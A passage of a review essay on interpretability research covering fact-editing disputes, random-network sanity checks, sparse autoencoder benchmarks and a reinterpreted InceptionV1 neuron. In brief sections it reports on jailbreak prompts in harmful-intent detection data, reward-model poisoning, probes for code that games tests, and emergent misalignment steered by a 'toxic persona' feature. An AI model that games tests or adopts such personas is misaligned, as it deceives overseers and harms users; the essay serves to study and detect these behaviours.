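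Wu and colleagues had stronger objections to the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2 small's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could learn just to produce the other answer. This objection weakens their examples of misleading fact patches, but not the link to ROME, which they established separately from ROME's own edits.

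Makelov and colleagues had conceded that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation. The MLP block might contain two signals that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

A more recent analysis makes the dispute easier to resolve in practice. In the toy network, patching along one diagonal adds 4 to the output, patching along the other subtracts 4, and patching the whole plane does nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole in any network. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training a method to produce the largest possible effect will favor such parts. When they instead trained DAS to match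 the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers can apply this check without first deciding what counts as an illusion.

### Editing since 2025

Recent work casts doubt on the idea that a fact has a single location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, although it reports only a few such examples. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked two 8-billion-parameter models questions such as what Angela Merkel's mother tongue is. They let only some layers process her name and filled in the others from a prompt about Bill Gates. The models typically needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts a different set of layers also worked. They suggest that an edit might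 succeed by changing one step that retrieval depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

Edits also seem to leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a mask that would undo many different edits by setting a small set of weights to zero. They trained one mask for each combination of model and editing method, then tested it on edits not used in training. The original answer became more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. A mask trained on other facts could hardly have supplied the original answers, so the model must still have contained them. The edits worked largely by making later layers attend too strongly to the new signal, so that it outweighed the old one.

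Some of the practical success was also overstated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success rate on a set of questions fell from 95.5% to 58.5% under a more realistic evaluation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested editing methods with negated statements and fact-checking questions and found that even leading ones often rely on shortcuts.

Other results suggest that finding the right mechanism can still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of three models to edit. Editing the components that look up a fact made the old answer harder to recover through rewording or retraining than editing components chosen for their effect on the output. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons produced better edits than choosing layers by causal tracing. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore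 evidence against one way of locating facts, and against using edits to confirm it, but it does not show that location is irrelevant.

ROME let researchers change a model's output, but the explanation behind it made two predictions that failed. It predicted that edits to a fact would work best where tracing found the fact, and that a successful edit would replace the old fact. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that it would have failed if the explanation were wrong. The same caution applies to steering vectors, which can change a model's behaviour even when researchers can't fully explain how.

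### The four questions

Meng and colleagues claimed that middle-layer MLP blocks store facts, and that their edits showed where and how. The averages they reported were consistent with this claim but could not establish it for individual facts.

The decisive check was to trace and edit the same facts one by one, and Meng and colleagues had already supplied the methods and data it needed.

Hase and colleagues, from Google and the University of North Carolina, published their finding 11 months after the original paper. They were not part of the original team, but they thanked Meng and Bau for discussing the work with them. Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the finding ten months later, and the DAS researchers replied two months after that.

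ROME still works as a way to change a model's answers, though less reliably than its first scores suggested. The finding that MLP blocks matter at the end of the subject's name has also held up, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduced it in four newer models. The idea that tracing shows where to edit persists too, with less justification. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) still calls tracing an effective way to identify where models store facts, and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose which layers to edit. The quick correction is evidence against the incentives explanation, but the continued use of tracing for this purpose fits it better, because researchers can keep using a method that yields good scores despite evidence against its rationale.

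## Explanations obtained from untrained networks

Makelov and colleagues still found misleading directions after replacing an MLP block's weights with random numbers. Researchers can run a similar control on almost any interpretability method. A network with random weights has no learned mechanism to explain. If a method still produces a convincing explanation of it, an equally convincing explanation of a trained network is weak evidence that the method has found something the network learned.

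### Saliency maps and edge detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this control on saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an input influenced a network's decision. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random values in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they drew the maps again and compared them with the originals.

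In a second test, they shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled a seven, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess at new images, so a map of its decisions should look different from a map of a properly trained network's.

| Method | How it draws the map | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
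| Gradient | Measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines activations from a late layer according to their influence on the score | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Failed |
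| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the pixel values | Mixed |

The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that outlines objects without a network. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird might easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

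The results are mixed because multiplying a gradient by the input image can make an object visible whatever the network has learned. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero and the digit stands out. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the decision, and a correlation that took these signs into account fell to about zero almost immediately. But the outline of the object stayed visible, so a person could easily miss the change.

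Later writers disagreed a little about which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, and notes that some numerical measures detected changes that were hard to see. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also counts SmoothGrad as passing. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and its map of a random network still resembled a noisy edge detector. The textbook presents the check as a minimum requirement for any explanation method, and researchers still use it this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on its own new method and found that the maps changed considerably.

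### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. These produce far too many features for people to examine, so researchers often have a language model do it. The model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages activated the feature. The score is 0.5 if its judgments are no better than chance and 1 if they are perfect.

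Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. Each autoencoder processed 100 million tokens, and the team scored 100 of its features. They repeated this with copies of the models from before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For comparison, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that even repeated words had different inputs. Features from the trained and random models scored about the same, while features from the noise scored much worse.

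One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people at a tennis club, medical training equipment or running shoes. Many of the random models' features were like this, responding to a particular word regardless of its meaning. To measure the pattern, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across words,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

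where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on word $t$. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

The autoencoders had therefore found different things in the two kinds of model, although the average score did not show this. An early version of the paper suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, which appeared at a leading conference in 2026, concludes only that a high average score is not enough to show that they give such insight. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Anthropic's researchers had also tested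 sparse autoencoders on random weights in 2023 and found the features much less interpretable, so the result seems to depend on the model and the scoring method.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

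But the loosest restriction leaves more room for learning than it seems to. It requires each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting direction. That is a close match in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost at right angles.

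### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal methods can have the same problem as saliency maps and feature descriptions, even though, unlike them, they involve intervening on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by changing the network's internal state and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

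Suppose the prompt is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Here the giver, Kristi, was named second, so the answer is Juana. The researcher replaces the part of the network's state that supposedly holds this variable with its value from a sentence in which the giver was named first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should switch to Kristi. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

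Researchers locate the variable by training a map that re-expresses the network's activations so that one part of them holds the variable. DAS, the method at issue in the dispute over fact editing, allows only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not transform them in more complicated ways. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.

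The proof works because an unrestricted map can itself carry out the algorithm. It can identify the network's input from its activations, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and write back activations that make the network give that output. A perfect match is therefore evidence of the map's power, not of how the network works.

The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, so the evidence about random networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the indirect object task, the maps reached 100% accuracy even when the models' weights were random. On a simpler task of comparing pairs of inputs, they exceeded 80% with a random network. For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed at around 50%, which the team attributed to the map being too small.

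Two other results make the problem more manageable. The accuracy of linear maps followed the language model's progress much more closely, becoming nearly perfect only once the model had learned the task, although it was sometimes higher than the model's own. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so researchers can expose at least some false matches with little effort by testing on new names. But a linear map may miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

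### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in the salmon's brain appeared to be related to the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the many separate statistical tests that a brain scan involves, some of which will look significant by chance. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 out of 1,000 tests will look significant even when there is no real effect.

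*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. They correlated the activations of a BERT model with random weights with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and many of the correlations looked significant. The standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove that error. It would not catch a result that is far better than chance but no better than a random network would give.

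Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain it is and compare it with stated alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. For the comparison with random networks, Méloux and colleagues propose

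$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high as the trained one. If none of 100 random networks does, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 of them do, $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They found that probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but their test could not distinguish these probes from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, explained about 45% of the variation. Passing these trained embeddings through random layers reduced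 the figure to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that 38%.

Méloux and colleagues admit that researchers can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but the procedure makes that choice visible. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. This is sensible, provided nobody later presents the hypotheses as findings.

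### Structure that random networks inherit

One reply is that a random network, unlike a dead salmon's brain, preserves structure from its input. A random transformer still converts a given word to the same list of numbers each time. Suppose these numbers $x$ are a combination of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which combines the same features along different directions. A sparse autoencoder that recovers these features is working correctly. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but they left open which effect explains their main result.

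The architecture also contributes structure. Adebayo and colleagues note that image networks with random initial weights can remove noise from a picture or sharpen it without training data. They accept that an explanation that ignores the weights might still be informative about the architecture, and call their tests a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network learned to compute it. When a probe finds parts of speech in a random BERT, the information may really be there, since many words are nearly always nouns. The evidence of learning is how much better the probe does on the trained model, so the choice of control matters. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers shows what those layers add, while randomising everything also removes whatever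 the embeddings had learned.

Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the network changed completely, so they can't explain a particular network's decisions. Sparse autoencoders learned different features from trained and random models, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

The control is also easy to pass. A program that drew a picture from the last digits of a network's weights would pass, because the picture would change whenever the weights did, but the picture would explain nothing. To support an explanation of a trained network, researchers still need to show that the explanation predicts what the network will do.

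### The four questions

Researchers have cited saliency maps as evidence of why a network made its decision, high interpretability scores as evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found what a model learned, and accurate interventions as evidence of which algorithm a model uses. In each case, the evidence could have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing.

Rerunning the method on a random network changed how researchers interpreted its results. They could have done this for saliency maps from the start, since it needed nothing new. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, used more flexible maps than DAS normally allows.

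Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, published their check of saliency maps almost four years after guided backpropagation appeared in 2014. Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol published theirs a little over a year after Anthropic's 2023 work, which had included a similar control. Sutter and colleagues, at two Swiss universities, published in 2025, though earlier studies had found that causal methods sometimes did better than chance on random models. The saliency map delay fits the incentives explanation well, but the other two cases fit it less well because researchers in those areas had tested random networks early on.

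Gradient and GradCAM saliency maps passed the tests, and so did the evidence that trained models have more abstract features than random ones. Linear maps can still be used to test whether a network implements an algorithm, but only if we assume the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

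## Sparse autoencoders and their practical tests

A sparse autoencoder can score well for interpretability even when the model it explains has random weights, so researchers need another way to judge it. One option is to test whether it beats a simpler tool on a practical task. Few researchers tried this in the first year or so after sparse autoencoders became popular.

### A dictionary for activations

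A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition, the overlapping of features across a network's neurons. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which each number says how active one feature is. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions $d_j$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

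In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, $x$ had 2,304 numbers and $z$ had 73,728. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations times a coefficient, $\lambda$. Suppose two features with activations 2 and 1 leave an error of 0.50, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The loss is 0.50 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.80. Turning on a third feature at 0.5 might lower the error to 0.48, but the loss would rise to 0.83, so training favours leaving it off. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

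Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to find, so each feature needs a description afterwards. Researchers hoped the descriptions would add up to a readable list of everything a model represents. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks many of them saw such a list as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes.

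The early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for Arabic text, DNA sequences, legal terms and scientific citations in small models. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up made the model bring the bridge into every conversation. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) extended the method to GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders and studying their basic properties its two main goals, and publicly released a large set of them.

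### Keeping score without an answer key

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers couldn't count how many an autoencoder had found. Instead, they measured how accurately it rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. They needed both numbers because an autoencoder can copy its input if it may use every feature, and can be perfectly sparse if it uses none. This trade-off was easy to measure and gave researchers a simple way to show that a new design was better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024.

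It was much harder to say what an improvement meant. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team looks back on a year spent largely on sparse autoencoders. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and the team asks, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It could not infer from a smaller error what the autoencoder could do. It now thinks it made serious tactical mistakes and would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks.

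Korznikov and colleagues showed that the reconstruction score can be a poor measure of how many true features an autoencoder finds. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One design recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three only 7% to 9%. The features they found were nearly all common. A rare feature seldom reduces the reconstruction error, so training only weakly favors learning it, even though it may be what a safety researcher is looking for.

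Real activations may not be built this way, but better reconstruction has not led to clearly better results on real models either. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend in the usefulness of the eight designs, but it was not statistically significant. More recently, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved reconstruction, but average accuracy on eight classification tasks rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. The paper does not claim that the new design is more interpretable.

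### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of prompts absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that do not hold in new data. The team expected a probe limited to a few readable features to avoid these accidental patterns and generalise better.

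They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The team also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look dangerous.

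They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with around 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

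The autoencoder discarded useful information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained an ordinary probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The features also helped expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting clues before training the probes it compared, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the ordinary probe's success.

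### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks, because any single task might happen to suit ordinary probes. The tasks included recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and happy tweets. The researchers also trained probes on very few examples, on unbalanced classes and on partly wrong labels, to see whether the autoencoder had an advantage under those conditions.

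Their main comparison simulates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods would improve the practitioner's results on fresh test data. With plenty of good training data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding the probes didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either. With wrong labels, validation data can't be trusted, so they compared the methods directly and again found no advantage for the autoencoder.

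Autoencoder probes also generalised worse on most of eight tasks with altered test data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed this limitation.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using features from every token in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across tokens. The same thing kept happening throughout the project. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were "initially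 tricked by promising results" that disappeared against stronger baselines.

Marks objected that these experiments don't measure the autoencoder's quality. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a task such as detecting harmful intent may not depend on only a few of those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point. The objection is a good reason not to treat the results as proof that the features are wrong, but someone deciding whether to use an autoencoder would still do better with an ordinary probe.

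### Results since then

Several later studies support the negative results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used probes to monitor AI agents' decisions about when to use tools. Ordinary probes beat autoencoder probes on every reported measure in two models, but the study kept the autoencoder because people can inspect its features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but did only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

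*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found another case of lost information when it examined a published probe that detects code written to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. Only 26% of the probe's signal survived reconstruction. Switching off the features that best matched the probe changed about a third of its answers on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the originals. Anyone who checked only the reconstruction would have greatly overestimated how much those features affected the probe's answers.

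One exception is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which tested probes for finding names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an AI agent. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the probes on invented messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Autoencoder probes generalized much better to the real messages than ordinary probes did, although they had no advantage on English alone. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, put them into use. A smaller model the team fine-tuned for the task matched the autoencoder probes at finding exact details and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be especially useful.

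*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a clearer reversal. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. The study tested ways to detect tampering in a reward model whose training data had been deliberately poisoned. Detectors using autoencoder features did far better than those using the original activations, with every classifier tested.

The evidence is mixed, though ordinary probes did better in the broadest comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in tasks, training information and baselines explain much of the apparent disagreement. They warn that even if sparse autoencoders beat other methods on a task in a fair comparison, this would not show that the model itself uses the features.

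### Looking for unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent already knows what to look for and can collect examples of it, so an ordinary probe or asking a language model will usually be enough. But a researcher studying why some headlines attract more clicks than others doesn't know which concepts to test, and an autoencoder provides thousands of candidates.

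Their main example is a method that Movva and others developed for generating hypotheses:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Ask a language model to describe each selected feature.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The researchers also applied it to the human judgments that companies use to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to mark down those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

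Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less damage in this kind of work. A harmful-intent detector is bad if it misses half the harmful prompts, but a feature that misses half the headlines about protests can still lead researchers to suspect that such headlines attract clicks. They can then test the idea by labeling the headlines directly, without using the autoencoder again.

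This account of how to use the tool is persuasive, but its division between known and unknown concepts is less clear than it sounds. Autoencoder probes did well at finding personal details, which are a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also matched some of the autoencoder's discoveries with simpler methods. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an autoencoder feature led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, which would have led them to the same conclusion. The autoencoder still has an advantage when several patterns are present, because an ordinary probe combines them into one direction.

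A discovery about headlines also adds little to our understanding of how a language model works. Here the autoencoder is a tool for analysing text, much like document clustering. To support the original hope, it would have to reveal something unexpected about a model.

### The toxic persona

A good candidate comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined this in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. Of the features it tested, feature 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment.

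This feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the text used to train GPT-4o. It responded in real chat data to jailbreaks that tell the assistant to take on a different character. OpenAI's researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It suggested a non-obvious explanation, which is that the bad examples strengthen a kind of character the model had already learned from its training text.

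In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on four other models. Misalignment training again strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

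The explanation did not predict that text with the right subject matter would be insufficient to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses or phrasing typical of AI-generated text was also important. Still, the discovery correctly predicted what interventions would do and what other models would contain, so it meets most of this report's definition of understanding.

It is less clear that the discovery needed a sparse autoencoder. A researcher could subtract a model's average activations before misalignment training from those afterwards, then look for text that matches the difference. This might also have found text involving villains, though the difference would include everything else that the training changed. A direct comparison of the two methods would best test the discovery defence.

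### A fashion or a fair bet

Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders, but would continue to use them and to study models in other ways. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who count sparse autoencoders among the field's disappointments, describe the change more broadly, saying that Google DeepMind has deprioritised mechanistic interpretability.

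Investing in sparse autoencoders was reasonable at first, because superposition was a real obstacle, the method offered a plausible way around it, and nobody could have known in 2023 how far it would go. The way researchers measured progress is harder to defend. They tried to improve reconstruction and sparsity with each new design, but rarely made simple comparisons with probes. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. Smith and colleagues, who had themselves invested in the method, "speculate that the field is over-invested" in it.

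Easy metrics therefore seem to have prolonged work on sparse autoencoders, which had been a reasonable bet. The researchers still changed their minds, and a leading conference published Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results. But Smith and colleagues released their negative results as a forum post because they did not think the material suited a paper.

### The four questions

The first studies correctly claimed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features. The larger claim, that these features would add up to a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, was mostly a hope. Researchers still invested in the method as if better reconstruction would bring them closer to that list.

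Comparing autoencoder features with ordinary probes on practical tasks changed how researchers viewed autoencoders. Probes were a standard tool long before 2023, so researchers could have made this comparison from the start.

Kantamneni and colleagues published their results 16 months after Anthropic's first paper on the method, and Smith and colleagues published theirs a month later. Both groups included people from Google DeepMind who had helped develop sparse autoencoders, so this correction came from inside the field.

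Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding mistakes in datasets and suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the results of clinical trials, autoencoder features matched 58 attributes of the trials reasonably well, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons, and using them did not reduce predictive accuracy. The features are often more readable than the alternatives, but a readable feature can still miss some expressions of the concept it appears to represent, such as the French for "living room".

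## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too tangled to read. That belief owes a lot to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and to one of its neurons in particular. Unit 55 in layer 4e fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make this neuron famous, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread it.

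### Six things and four neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented the neuron as polysemantic because cats and cars have no apparent connection. It also described a circuit in which a car detector's signal seemed to spread into several neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

The neuron soon became a standard example. The popular blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to introduce the problem. The beginners' explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* considered whether such a neuron might track something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If so, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers had tried this with similar neurons and found that "they only activate on cats and cars".

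As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is a proposed cause of it. Suppose a network has four neurons and needs to recognise six things. With one neuron for each thing, it could recognise only four. It can fit in all six by giving each thing a different pair of neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
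| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | on | on | off | off |
| Car | on | off | on | off |
| Tree | on | off | off | on |
| Boat | off | on | on | off |
| Clock | off | on | off | on |
| Bread | off | off | on | on |

A later neuron can recognise a cat by checking that neurons 1 and 2 are both on. But a car next to a boat turns on neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the network also detects a cat that isn't there. If pictures rarely contain two of the six things, the benefit of sharing neurons still outweighs these errors. With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent many more things than it has neurons.

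Neuron 1 now responds to cats, cars and trees. They share it only because each had to be encoded somewhere, and many other arrangements would have worked equally well. Anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would learn very little.

### A V shape

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He works at Goodfire, the company behind the Rakuten probes.

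Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of Cammarata's essay, explains how he reinterpreted the neuron. Researchers had relied on artificial images that a program adjusts until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to make the neuron fire. Cammarata kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's value. V shapes such as foxes' faces, flames, the spray from a fireboat and the pointed fronts of cars raised the value, while round shapes such as balls and wheels lowered it.

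Cammarata reinterprets the car circuit in a similar way. On his reading, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the car signal passes through them before it reaches separate circuits for cars and dogs. If the superposition account is right, later neurons should recover "car" by reading the right combination of dog neurons, as the cat detector in the example reads neurons 1 and 2. Cammarata found that nothing reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right form, so the best-known example of a feature hidden among others may have been the only one.

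Cammarata's broader evidence comes from training new versions of the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had made sense, which he blames on an architecture that overloaded the later layers and on weak tools that made those layers look even worse. He trained the new versions with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

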